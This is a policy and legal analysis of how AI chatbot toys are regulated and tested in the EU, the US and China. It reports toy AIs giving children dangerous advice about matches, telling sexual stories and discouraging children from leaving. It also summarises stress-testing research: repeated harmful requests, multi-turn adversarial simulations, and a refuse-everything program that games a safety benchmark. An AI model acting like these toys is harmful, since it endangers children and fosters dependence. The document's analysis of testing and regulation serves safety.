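Companies may have to report a hazard even before a child is hurt. Under section 15(b), manufacturers, distributors and retailers must immediately tell the CPSC if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect which could create a substantial product hazard. Published tests of a toy that explains how to light matches might well be such information. Feldman reminded toy makers to report if they "receive reports of harm", but the duty in the Act is wider, because information about a defect can be enough.

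### When the harm is distress or dependence

If the toy instead describes a massacre and the child has nightmares for months, much of the argument stays the same, because the reply still comes from the toy's operation and the guardrails still failed. But it is unclear whether the child has suffered an "injury".

The child has arguably suffered a harm that the Act covers. Lawyers sometimes use "personal injury" to include mental suffering, and the Act's definition is not expressly limited to physical harm. A diagnosed anxiety disorder could also be a "serious illness". But Feldman says that injury has meant physical injury throughout the agency's history, and that covering other harm would be "a novel expansion of the agency's mandate". Decades of consistent practice are good evidence of what a law means, but they are not conclusive.

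Courts would not have to accept Feldman's reading, because the Supreme Court ended the rule that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A future commission that wanted to cover mental harm could not count on deference either. American courts also rarely order an agency to start an enforcement case, so as long as the CPSC takes the narrow view, a court may never get to reject it.

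Even if the Act covers mental illness, the illness has to be "serious or frequent", so most distress, such as one bad night after a frightening story, would not qualify.

Emotional dependence is even harder to treat as a safety risk. A toy can have a design defect even when it works as its maker intended, so the CPSC could argue that a robot is defective if it repeatedly discourages children from leaving, as Miko 3 did with testers. But the agency would also need evidence that the design makes children ill.

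False information would count, as in the EU, only if it could lead to injury or illness.

### Electrical, mechanical and thermal hazards

The *Federal Hazardous Substances Act* (1960) is a less promising basis for action, even though it mentions toys directly. Under the provision that names toys, a toy counts as a "hazardous substance" if the CPSC determines by regulation that it presents an electrical, mechanical or thermal hazard. Such a toy is banned unless an exemption applies.

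An electrical hazard must involve electric shock, so it does not cover dialogue. A thermal hazard is an unreasonable risk of injury or illness "because of heat as from heated parts, substances, or surfaces". Heat injured the burned child, but it came from the match. The natural reading is that the heat should come from the toy, as it would if a battery overheated.

The definition of a mechanical hazard is slightly broader. It lists eight dangers, including breakage, sharp points, moving parts and pieces a child might swallow. A ninth clause adds "any other aspect of the article's design or manufacture". Read literally, that clause could include the design of a toy's guardrails.

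A court would probably not read the ninth clause so literally. When a general phrase follows a list of specific items, judges often limit it to things of the same kind, and the other eight items all concern the toy as a physical object. The heading "mechanical" also supports this narrower reading. The CPSC could reply that the ninth clause must cover something the other eight do not. Even so, the clause fits an unusual physical defect, such as an odd kind of loose wheel, far better than it fits a conversation about matches.

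The procedure is also slow. The CPSC normally has to propose a regulation, take public comments and defend it in court if an affected company sues. It can ban a toy by order in the meantime if it finds an imminent hazard to public health, but it would still have to show that the hazard is electrical, mechanical or thermal. The Consumer Product Safety Act is the better choice for the match example.

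### What the toy safety standard covers

A safety rule that mentions a toy's replies would be the most direct way to regulate them. ASTM International's toy standard, F963, was voluntary until Section 106 of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 made it mandatory. Section 106 also lets new editions become law. ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) of a revision, which normally takes effect after 180 days. The CPSC can block the revision by deciding within 90 days that it does not improve safety.

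The 2023 edition, F963-23, became mandatory in April 2024. It covers hazards such as small parts, sharp edges, magnets, batteries, cords, flammable materials and toxic metals. It also limits how loud a toy can be but doesn't regulate the content of its speech. Duckworth's office confirmed in August 2026 that no federal safety standard addressed the AI inside a toy (*Duckworth-Murkowski Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children from Dangers of AI Toys*, 2026).

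ASTM could change this without waiting for Congress by adding a requirement that toys refuse to explain how to light matches or where to find pills. Once the requirement became mandatory, the CPSC would not need to prove that a toy violating it was defective. The Consumer Product Safety Act makes it unlawful to sell a product that does not comply with a CPSC safety rule (Congressional Research Service, *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, 2018).

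Feldman encouraged this approach in general terms. He said that the CPSC was "looking to industry to set standards" and praised its long cooperation with the toy industry through the F963 committee, but he announced no working group on what toys say. He also wanted any standards to match the agency's reading of its powers, so the CPSC would probably resist a requirement about sexual content or emotional dependence. It would be more likely to accept a requirement about matches and pills, because that would aim to prevent physical injuries.

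ASTM has a separate guide for connected products, F3463. The current edition, *Standard Guide for Ensuring the Safety of Connected Consumer Products* (2026), covers physical safety hazards that arise from a product's connectivity. It applies to products that need testing for cybersecurity weaknesses that could affect how safely they work. For example, an attacker might switch off the control that stops a robot's battery from overheating. A toy bear can tell a sexual story without having been attacked or becoming physically dangerous.

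ASTM's 2021 edition expressly excluded privacy and data security from its definition of safety. It even excluded physical harm that might result from a data breach, such as an assault by a stranger who found a child's address in leaked recordings.

ASTM has since added guidance on AI. In ASTM's announcement, Travis Norton, a member from the compliance company Compliance & Risks, says that companies should conduct a safety assessment before they put a product that uses AI on the market. A toy maker could use such an assessment to look for dangerous advice, since a reply that arrives over the internet and leads to a burn is arguably a physical hazard created by connectivity. But F3463 is a guide, not a mandatory standard, and ASTM intends companies to use it together with the standard for their product, which for toys is F963.

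### What the CPSC has said about connected products and AI

By 2018, the CPSC had accepted that software can make a product dangerous. In a notice that year for a public hearing on connected products, it asked about products that become hazardous when someone changes their code, and about injuries such as burns and shocks. It excluded personal data security and privacy because it did not consider them consumer product hazards that it would address.

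The CPSC makes the same distinction for AI toys. In January 2026, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey wrote to the agency about AI in children's toys. Feldman replied by letter on 13 February. *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026), an article on the law blog Retail Consumer Products Law, reports that he wrote that the agency was neither equipped nor authorised to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm.

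In his Toy Fair speech three days later, Feldman added that the CPSC's injury data had produced no evidence of injuries to children from AI in toys. He meant this to reassure, and it does suggest that AI toys are not already sending large numbers of children to hospital. It is much weaker evidence against rarer injuries, because the data come from hospitals, which may never learn that a toy was involved. The data are also a poor guide to psychological harm, which the agency says it cannot evaluate.

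The CPSC may also be poorly equipped in practice, since its laboratories test for lead and small parts and few of its staff may know how to test a language model or assess its effects on a four-year-old. That is a good reason for Congress to be careful about simply giving the agency a new task. But the CPSC already knows a great deal about burns, so its lack of AI expertise is a weaker reason for ignoring AI advice that leads to them.

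### A commission with one member

By law, the CPSC has five commissioners, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The president may remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. But President Trump removed the three Democrats in May 2025, and in July the Supreme Court let the removals stand while the commissioners' lawsuit continued. According to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC)*, Commissioner Douglas Dziak announced his resignation on 22 August, leaving Feldman as the only member.

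One member is not a quorum under the Act, which normally requires three. Two are enough if vacancies have reduced the commission to three members, or for six months if vacancies have reduced it to two. According to Product Safety Letter, a trade publication, Feldman received sole power in August 2025 to take steps that usually require a majority. A company disputing an order could have questioned whether one person had the authority to issue it.

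Feldman reported that the CPSC issued a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025, covering 26 million products, along with nearly 90,000 notices asking for the removal of third-party sellers' listings. He said the agency's priorities were stopping dangerous imports, especially from China, and reducing regulatory burdens. Many AI toys are Chinese imports, so the CPSC might stop some of them for physical faults, but this would not address a physically sound toy whose AI has poor guardrails.

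Feldman was the only commissioner when he stated the agency's position on AI toys. That week, Product Safety Letter's *Sessions Nomination Could Create 3-0 Republican CPSC* (2026) reported that the president had nominated Karen Diebel Sessions and that another Republican nominee was awaiting confirmation. Consumer Reports later addressed its *CR letter to CPSC on Sensory Gel Squishy Toys* to Feldman and Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze. Three commissioners are enough to make rules and issue orders, so the lack of a quorum no longer explains why the CPSC has not acted on dialogue hazards, and the larger obstacle is now the agency's view of its own authority.

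### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have responded to the gap by proposing to study AI toys or ban them, and neither approach would have the CPSC judge what a particular toy says.

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (S. 5171), would have the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine start a study of AI toys within six months. The study would assess the risk of injury to children, "including physical, mental, emotional, and social injury". The CPSC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have two years from the bill's enactment to give Congress a joint plan, with recommendations for new laws, rules or standards.

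The bill's wording suggests that its drafters doubted that "injury" alone would cover mental harm. But that wording applies only to the study. The bill would not change the definition in the Consumer Product Safety Act or give the CPSC new power to regulate toys. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 5 August 2026, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth.

A study would at least produce some of the evidence a future rule would need, but it would cause a delay, during which children would keep using the toys.

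*H.R. 8382* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would ban making, importing or selling children's toys that incorporate an AI chatbot, starting 180 days after enactment. A breach would count as a violation of the Consumer Product Safety Act, so the CPSC could enforce the ban without proving that a toy had a defect or that a child might become ill. The office of Congressman Blake Moore, the bill's sponsor, cites privacy, addictive patterns of use and explicit content as reasons for the ban.

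The ban would cover more than generative AI. H.R. 8382 defines a chatbot as technology that uses AI or machine learning to hold interactive conversations. A doll that used machine learning to choose among recorded lines might therefore be illegal, even if someone had checked every line. The Senate bill excludes scripted replies. A manufacturer could also argue that a toy doesn't "incorporate" a chatbot that runs on a remote server, but a court would probably reject that argument because it would exempt most of the toys the ban is meant to cover.

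Another Senate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, S. 4855, would regulate chatbot providers in general and is not about toy safety. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) lists harmful content and unhealthy emotional dependence among the concerns. These concerns are closer to the psychological harm that the CPSC says it cannot address.

The Toy Association's *AI in Toys* reports that a White House policy framework from 20 March 2026 also asked Congress to strengthen protection for minors who use AI and to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

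### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The FTC can already act against some AI toy companies on different grounds, because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

The Pixie-Paw cat would be a good candidate for a deception case, because what the toy said to testers did not match its maker's promise of "safe roleplay." The FTC would have to show only that the advertising was likely to mislead parents, not that any child had been injured. In March 2026, Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand called for an investigation into whether toy companies were marketing such products unfairly and deceptively, according to Duckworth's office.

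The FTC's power over unfair practices comes closer to covering safety. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC accepted that unwarranted health and safety risks can meet this test, so the burned child's injury could matter to the FTC too. But the FTC also said that emotional impact would not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so distress and dependence face some of the same difficulty there as at the CPSC.

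The FTC can also address AI toys through children's privacy law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires online services for children under 13 to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information. An AI toy that sends recordings of a child's voice to a server can fall under this law. In a letter to Miko, the Office of Senator Blackburn (2026) reported that the company had left what appeared to be all of its toy's audio replies open to the public, from thousands and possibly tens of thousands of conversations with children.

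A company can follow the privacy law fully, getting a parent's consent, encrypting every recording and deleting it promptly, and still sell a toy that gives dangerous advice, such as how to light a match.

In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into AI companion chatbots and children. The inquiry may show how companies test their products and handle complaints. But the FTC does not write toy safety standards or approve toys before sale, and its cases usually depend on how a company has treated its customers. If it challenged the words "safe roleplay" on the box, the maker might remove them and keep selling the toy cat unchanged.

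## Who checks a toy before it is sold

No government agency in the EU or the United States has to approve an ordinary toy before it goes on sale. In the EU, the manufacturer is responsible for the checks and sometimes must use a notified body. In the United States, an independent laboratory tests children's toys, and the manufacturer or importer then certifies them. Under either system, someone will pull at an AI bear's eyes and inspect its battery compartment, but it is much less certain that anyone will check what it says.

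Suppose a company in Shenzhen makes a plush bear for children aged three and over and wants to sell it in the EU, the United States and China. The bear connects over Wi-Fi to another company's language model.

### The manufacturer's own assessment

In the EU, the manufacturer checks the bear first. The TSR requires the manufacturer to carry out a safety assessment covering the hazards the bear may present and how far children would be exposed to them, and to update it whenever more relevant information becomes available. The TSR gives no method for assessing speech. Recital 60 calls on the Commission to publish practical guidelines on safety assessments for smaller companies, but the binding article on help for these companies mentions only guidelines on the digital product passport.

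The assessment goes into a technical file, which the manufacturer keeps for at least ten years. Annex V's list of required contents suits a conventional toy. It includes components, materials, chemicals, suppliers' safety data sheets and factory addresses, but does not mention a language model, the manufacturer's instructions to the model or records of test conversations. However, Article 27 also requires "all relevant data or details" of how the manufacturer made the toy safe. A company that relies on guardrails to keep its toy safe should therefore document them.

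Usually nobody outside the company reads this file unless a notified body is involved. A market surveillance authority can ask for it, normally with a 30-day deadline. If the file is incomplete, the authority can make the manufacturer pay for a test by a notified body. The company that imports the bear into the EU has to make sure the manufacturer has done the assessment and prepared the file, but doesn't have to repeat the work. A shop checks for markings, warnings and instructions, and neither the shop nor the importer has to test what the bear says.

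### When a notified body has to examine the toy

The European Commission describes two routes: the manufacturer checks the toy itself, or a notified body examines it. Under both the Toy Safety Directive and the TSR, a manufacturer may check the toy itself only if it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. It needs a notified body if no such standards exist, if it has applied them only in part, or if the Official Journal published one of the standards with a restriction that affects the toy. It also needs one if it thinks the toy's nature, design, construction or purpose calls for outside examination.

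No current standard covers what a toy says. *Drafting for compliance* (2025), a training presentation by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, includes European Commission slides that list ten parts of the main toy standard, EN 71, and a separate standard for electric toys, EN 62115. These standards cover subjects such as flammability, finger paints and trampolines. A toy that meets them is presumed to comply with the law, but only with the requirements that the standards cover.

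Because of this gap, a notified body should have to check the AI bear. Article 26 of the TSR allows a manufacturer to check a toy without one if the standards cover "all relevant safety requirements for the toy identified in the safety assessment". The general safety requirement is one of the TSR's essential safety requirements. If the assessment finds that the bear's speech could endanger a child, that requirement is relevant and no standard covers the danger.

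The better reading is that an AI toy with a recognised dialogue hazard needs outside examination, though a manufacturer could cite recital 69 against this. The recital describes self-assessment as adequate where standards cover "all the particular safety requirements", meaning those in Annex II. On that reading, a toy bear that follows EN 71 and EN 62115 would not need a notified body, whatever it says to children. The Commission's training slides give this view some practical support, because they describe EN 71 as the standard for "all properties other than electrical". But the wording of an article outweighs a recital, and the slides have no legal force.

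This process is weak because the manufacturer decides which hazards its own assessment lists. If it never lists speech, it can apply the usual standards, find no gap in them and approve the bear itself. Leaving out an obvious hazard would break the rules, but an authority would have to discover the omission after the bear was on sale. So the manufacturers that think most carefully about what their toys say are the most likely to pay for an outside examination.

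If the bear does go to a notified body, it undergoes EU-type examination, in which the body studies the technical file and usually a sample of the toy. Where the manufacturer has not followed a harmonised standard, the notified body must carry out "appropriate examinations and tests" to check whether the manufacturer's own solution meets the essential safety requirements. The bear's guardrails are that solution, and the notified body would have to devise its own way to test them because no harmonised standard sets a method for testing open-ended conversation.

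One form of type examination relies on documents without a sample of the toy. This may work for a simple change to a familiar toy, but it would be a poor way to examine a language model, because a description of the model's guardrails is weak evidence of what the toy will say.

A toy that passes gets a certificate with a colour image of the toy, a description that includes its dimensions, and a list of the tests. The notified body can attach conditions, so it could approve the bear only with a particular language model and set of instructions. The certificate must be reviewed at least every five years, but a language model can change many times in that period. Some changes to the toy need further approval sooner.

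### What the standards committees are doing

The European committee CEN/TC 52, led by the Danish standards body, is responsible for toy safety standards, according to CEN-CENELEC. Most of its recent work follows an October 2022 request from the European Commission for new and revised standards. The testing company Intertek (2025) reports that by October 2025 the committee's parent body had published 11 new toy standards and expected to approve four more the next month.

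The Commission told standards writers in November 2025 that it would make a new request to support the TSR. In its slide about the request, it described the coming law as improving protection "in particular from harmful chemicals" and did not mention AI or mental health. One slide is weak evidence of what the request will contain, but its emphasis on chemicals matches the TSR's.

A standard has to support a legal requirement, and the TSR gives a committee little basis for a standard on mental health. The negotiators were aware of the subject, since in 2025 the presidency of the Council, which represents national governments, circulated a draft compromise specifically on mental health, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for Regulation on the safety of toys* (2025). A committee could still write a standard on dangerous advice under the general safety requirement without settling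 what "health" means.

Under the TSR, the Commission could set common specifications of its own only in exceptional cases. It would first have to ask the standards bodies for a standard, and they would have to refuse, miss the deadline or produce something inadequate.

Once the Official Journal had cited a standard for dialogue, a manufacturer that followed it in full would no longer need a notified body and could test the bear itself. This might still be an improvement, because the manufacturer would have to pass a defined test. If the standard were weak, though, the bear would be presumed to comply with the law without an outside examination or adequate testing.

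### The CE marking and the digital product passport

After the assessment, the manufacturer puts the CE marking on the bear. The marking is the manufacturer's own declaration that the toy meets the requirements, though many shoppers probably take it as a sign of official approval. A bear can carry the marking even if no notified body has examined the toy.

From August 2030 every model of toy will also need a digital product passport, an online record that people can open by scanning a QR code or similar on the toy. The passport replaces the current declaration of conformity and must list the laws the toy complies with, the standards the manufacturer used and any notified body that issued a certificate. It must also list certain allergenic fragrances, but it has no field for the language model, its supplier or the tests of the guardrails.

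The passport could still help inspectors. If the bear's passport lists only EN 71 and EN 62115 and does not name a notified body, the manufacturer probably did not treat speech as a hazard. Inspectors could search for AI toys with passports like this and ask for their technical files first. The Commission can also add fields to the passport to keep up with technical progress, so it could require the name of the AI model without a new law.

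Customs officers will check electronically that an imported toy has an entry in the passport registry and that its product code matches. Under Article 23, releasing the toy does not prove that it complies with the law.

### Whether a toy's chatbot is high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its most demanding requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. An AI system that is a toy, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the toy must undergo third-party conformity assessment. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act, narrowing the definition of a safety component and clarifying the rule on third-party assessment.

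A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure or malfunction endangers health and safety.

The manufacturer gave the bear a language model so that it could talk and play, so the model does not have a safety purpose. An AI filter that screens the model's replies for dangerous advice seems to have one. If purpose were the only test, a manufacturer that added a filter could face heavier duties than one that left it out.

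The failure test avoids this result because it can cover the language model too. If the guardrails fail and the bear tells a four-year-old how to strike a match, the child is in danger. The amendments exclude AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of functions such as user assistance and convenience, so the manufacturer might call the chatbot a convenience. But under the new Article 6(1b), an AI system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

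The manufacturer has a better argument that a harmful reply is not a "failure" in the usual sense, because language models sometimes give bad answers even when their software is running normally. This argument is weaker if the manufacturer had instructed the model to refuse such questions, because the bear then did something its maker had tried to prevent. For sexual content or emotional dependence, the manufacturer could also dispute whether "health" includes mental health.

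One could also argue that the whole bear is an AI system that is itself a toy. Recital 42 of the amendments refers to AI systems "constituting machinery", so lawmakers evidently accept that an AI system can be a physical object. But this argument is less convincing because recital 15 of the TSR discusses only toys with AI as a safety component, and toy law excludes standalone interactive software.

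A toy can meet the condition about third-party assessment even if its manufacturer avoids a notified body by following harmonised standards, as toy manufacturers often can. Under Recital 15 of the TSR, the manufacturer's choice of procedure should not affect the classification. Otherwise, a manufacturer could escape the AI Act's main requirements by following EN 71. The amended Article 43(3) of the AI Act supports this reading, because it sets conditions for manufacturers that assess high-risk products themselves. Those conditions would be pointless if self-assessment meant that a product was not high-risk.

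A third-party assessment does not count towards a high-risk classification if the product needs it only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The bear's Wi-Fi connection alone therefore does not make its chatbot high-risk.

A chatbot that could give young children physically dangerous advice probably meets both conditions. This is less clear for a chatbot whose only likely harm is psychological. No court has had to decide, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

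### What high-risk status would change

If the bear's chatbot is high-risk, its conversation should get much closer attention. The AI Act requires the manufacturer to run a system for managing risks throughout the product's life, test the chatbot against metrics chosen in advance, and consider whether it is likely to harm people under 18. These requirements become part of the toy's conformity assessment. The manufacturer can assess the bear without a notified body only if, besides following the toy standards, it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the AI Act's technical requirements.

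High-risk status would also help with the problem of divided control, because the AI Act, unlike toy law, imposes duties on the model's supplier. The supplier and the manufacturer of a high-risk system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. A toy maker that could not get this help would have trouble completing its assessment.

Notified bodies for toys will need new skills. The amendments let some of them assess high-risk AI temporarily under their existing authorisation, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A new list of codes separates toys from other products and generative AI from other technologies, so a notified body's designation should show whether it is competent to assess toys that use generative AI or only those with simpler AI.

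The high-risk rules for AI in products such as toys will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than lawmakers first planned. According to the amendments, the delay is due to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. If the first unit of a toy model reaches the EU market before that date, the company can keep selling new units of that model without meeting the high-risk rules, provided the design does not change significantly.

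The Commission must ask the standards bodies "without undue delay" for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together. For toys, this is probably the best opportunity to get a standard on dialogue. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where product laws already protect people well enough to replace some of the AI Act's requirements. Such an exemption would be hard to justify for toys, because the TSR leaves AI-specific requirements to the AI Act.

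### Rules that apply to every AI toy

Some parts of the AI Act apply whether or not a chatbot is high-risk. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age and materially distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company did not intend this effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

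The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban include the example of an AI toy that keeps children playing by rewarding them for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing on furniture. A robot that used guilt and rewards to stop children from leaving might also break the ban if the effect on them was serious enough. The ban is harder to apply to a single careless answer about matches, which may endanger a child without exploiting the child's age, or to a graphic account of a massacre, which may distress a child without changing what the child does.

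The 2026 amendments added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. They deal mainly with depictions of people, so they would not usually cover a toy that talks about sexual practices.

Article 5 makes it illegal to sell a toy that breaks the ban, but it does not require a separate examination before sale. The AI Act's transparency rules don't require one either. They normally require that people be told they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, but a toy that does this can still give dangerous advice.

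The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which mostly applies from December 2027, classes internet-connected toys that speak, film or track a child's location as "important products". These toys need a third-party assessment unless the manufacturer has applied suitable standards, common specifications or a recognised certification scheme. The assessment covers cybersecurity, so it could reveal a flaw that lets a stranger take over a toy's voice, but it does not cover what the toy says when it is working normally.

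In the MediaLaws essay, Dushi warns that these overlapping laws make separate authorities responsible for the same toy without coordinating their work. One office might examine the bear's seams, another its encryption and a third its AI, with each assuming that another had considered how the bear's conversation affects a child.

### Laboratory tests in the United States

American law requires outside testing for more toys than EU law does. Before a company sells a children's product such as the bear, it must send samples to a laboratory that the CPSC has accepted for the relevant tests. This applies even if the toy follows every standard. If the toy stays in production, the company must have it retested, usually at least once a year.

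When the bear passes, the company issues a Children's Product Certificate. For a bear made in Shenzhen, the American importer normally issues it. The certificate identifies the toy, the company, the laboratory, the dates and places of manufacture and testing, and every safety rule the toy has to meet.

The laboratory tests a toy for the hazards covered by safety rules, such as small parts, lead and excessive noise. None of those rules limits what a toy may say, so the laboratory has no legal test for speech and the certificate has no place to record a result. The certificate could therefore be accurate even if a talking bear told every tester where to find knives.

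A laboratory could still test what the bear says if its customer paid for the test, and a careful company might want the results. But the laboratory could report only that the bear had passed a private test, whose value would depend on the questions and the pass mark.

In the EU, a notified body has to consider the general safety requirement, which can cover a hazard that no standard mentions. The closest American equivalent to that requirement is the CPSC's power over defective products, but laboratories do not certify that a toy is free of defects. The American system is stricter than the EU's about outside testing, but the tests have to cover less.

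If a mandatory ASTM requirement covered dangerous advice, laboratories could certify toys against it once the CPSC had set the conditions for accepting them to run the new test. Until then, any outside check of what the bear says would depend on the company or a retailer such as Amazon, which can set its own conditions for approving a product.

### Chinese rules on toys and AI companions

Because the bear comes from China, Chinese rules might influence its design even when it is sold elsewhere. China's mandatory toy standard, GB 6675.1-2025, falls within the China Compulsory Certificate, a certification scheme for products sold in the country, according to UL Solutions' *Toys* (2026). *New National Standard for Toys GB 6675-2025 to be Mandatory* (2025), a summary by the testing laboratory 中认联科, says the revised toy standard takes effect on 1 November 2026. The summary lists mechanical properties,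 flammability and chemicals among the standard's subjects, but does not list speech.

China's first mandatory general standard for children's products took effect on the same day, according to Bureau Veritas' *China Released General Safety Requirements for Children’s Products Standard GB 46523-2025* (2025). It covers products for children under 14.

China has gone further in its rules for AI services. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government departments issued interim measures on AI systems that imitate human personality and engage users in continuous emotional interaction. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reports that the measures set strict safeguards on content for minors and apply from 15 July 2026. Jing Daily's *AI toys are teaching Chinese Gen Alpha friendship* links the measures directly to toy companions and describes limits on emotional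 dependency, a requirement for guardian consent and restrictions on what the systems may remember.

These measures address emotional dependence far more directly than EU or American toy law. A rule on memory could change how a toy works, since a bear that stores less information about a child has fewer ways to encourage attachment. But the measures regulate AI services, and a company that sells the bear only abroad may not have to follow them. A company that sells it both in China and abroad could use different models and settings for each market, so compliance in China would be weak evidence about the replies a child hears in France.

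According to Yicai Global's *China to Promote AI Toys, Hike Safety Standards to Protect Kids*, China's industry ministry plans safety standards to ensure that AI toys do not endanger children's physical or mental health. This would put mental health into a toy standard, whereas European lawmakers have so far addressed it only in a recital.

MLex (2026) reports that China's market regulator urged toy companies in April to prepare for the EU's TSR, including what it called new oversight of AI-enabled toys. China shipped more than $8 billion of toys to the EU in 2025, so manufacturers have a strong reason to prepare. The notice may lead some of them to expect more detailed AI rules than the TSR contains.

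### The checks compared

| System | Who checks before sale | Against what | Whether speech is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU toy law, self-assessment | The manufacturer | Harmonised standards and its own safety assessment | Not in the standards; if the manufacturer identifies speech as a hazard, it probably needs a notified body |
| EU toy law, type examination | A notified body | The essential safety requirements, including the general one | Yes, if speech could harm health, but no standard sets a test |
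| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from August 2028) | The manufacturer or a notified body | Requirements on risk management, testing and other technical matters | Yes, if the chatbot is high-risk |
| EU AI Act, ban on exploiting children | No separate examination | Article 5 | Yes, if it distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (mostly from December 2027) | The manufacturer or a third party | Cybersecurity requirements | No |
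| US toy law | A CPSC-accepted laboratory, then the manufacturer or importer | ASTM F963 and other federal safety rules | Only its loudness |
| Chinese toy certification | A certification body | Mandatory toy standards | Apparently not |
| Chinese measures on human-like AI | Mainly the AI service provider | Safeguards on content and emotional dependence | Yes, for services within their scope |

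## How an open-ended conversation can be tested

A notified body would find it much harder to devise a dialogue test for an AI bear than to devise most toy tests. To check for small parts, a technician drops a loose piece into a cylinder about as wide as a toddler's throat, and the piece fails if it fits entirely inside. Another laboratory testing the same piece next year should get the same result.

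A conversation is far less stable, because the bear's answers are partly random and depend on what the child said earlier. Nobody can list in advance everything a child might say. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and randomness settings. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the outcome changed between runs, for example from a refusal to a partial answer. Larger models may be steadier, but a laboratory that asks each question only once could pass a toy that would fail a repeat of the same test.

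### What a test has to specify

Two laboratories could test the same talking bear carefully and reach opposite results unless the test method specified the child's age, the topics, the length of the conversations, the number of repeats, the grader and the pass mark.

A child's age matters in testing because models adapt their replies when given it. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) put 500 questions typical of children aged 7 to 11 to 13 models, and an AI grader scored the replies from 1 to 5. Telling the models the child's age range raised the average score by 1.67 points, while hints in the question that a child was speaking raised it by only 0.89. A laboratory should therefore test a toy at every age setting its app offers, and with the setting blank, because some parents won't fill it in.

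The topics should include every kind of dialogue hazard, along with ordinary questions about dinosaurs or bedtime. Without the ordinary questions, a toy bear that refuses to discuss anything would get a perfect score. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) ran a program that always gave the same refusal on the 500 child-safety prompts in *CAREBench*, and it passed 99.9% of them. They also withheld further prompts to check whether models do well only on the published ones. A standards committee would probably need to withhold some prompts too, although toy makers are used to knowing the exact test in advance.

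Short tests miss many failures. In *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), one AI played a user who pressed for harmful behaviour, while each of ten models played the user's companion. On average, 9.8% of conversations with a single reply were unsafe, compared with 28.1% of those with seven replies. In 84% of the unsafe seven-reply conversations, the first reply was safe. The percentages do not apply to toys, because the simulated users deliberately sought harmful behaviour and the study was not specifically about children. But the higher failure rate in longer conversations fits what PIRG's testers found when they talked to toys for up to an hour.

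To find rare failures, a laboratory needs to repeat the same request many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Only 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply when they took one reply to each, but 74% got at least one when they took 10,000. Innocent rewording could also change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a laboratory should vary the wording of its requests as well as repeat them. The researchers estimated these chances with 10 to 20 times fewer replies by steering the model towards harmful answers and then correcting for the steering. But this method requires access to the model's internal workings, which a toy laboratory will rarely have.

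Graders disagree too. When Krishna-Kumar and colleagues had a second parent judge replies to 30 of their prompts, the two parents agreed 78% of the time. A panel of three AI models agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other, which makes AI models an affordable substitute for parent graders but not a more precise one. Common Sense Media uses specialists in child development and other fields to help judge replies. A narrow rule would probably help more than a better grader, since people can agree more easily on whether a reply tells a child where to find knives than on whether it is "appropriate".

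Most graders would reward a toy for sending a worried child to a parent. That rule is sensible, but it can go wrong when the parent is the one causing harm. Arif and colleagues looked at 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing harm, and about a quarter recommended a parent or family member without any qualification.

China has an official pass mark for generative AI services in general. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, requires at least 90% of sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks, including endangering someone's physical or mental health. The standard's reference method uses at least 2,000 questions about those risks and at least 500 more that the service should not refuse. Because the questions concentrate on risky subjects, the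 10% allowance does not mean that one in ten everyday replies may be harmful, but it would still be a very lax limit for a toy that talks to three-year-olds.

### Testing the whole toy

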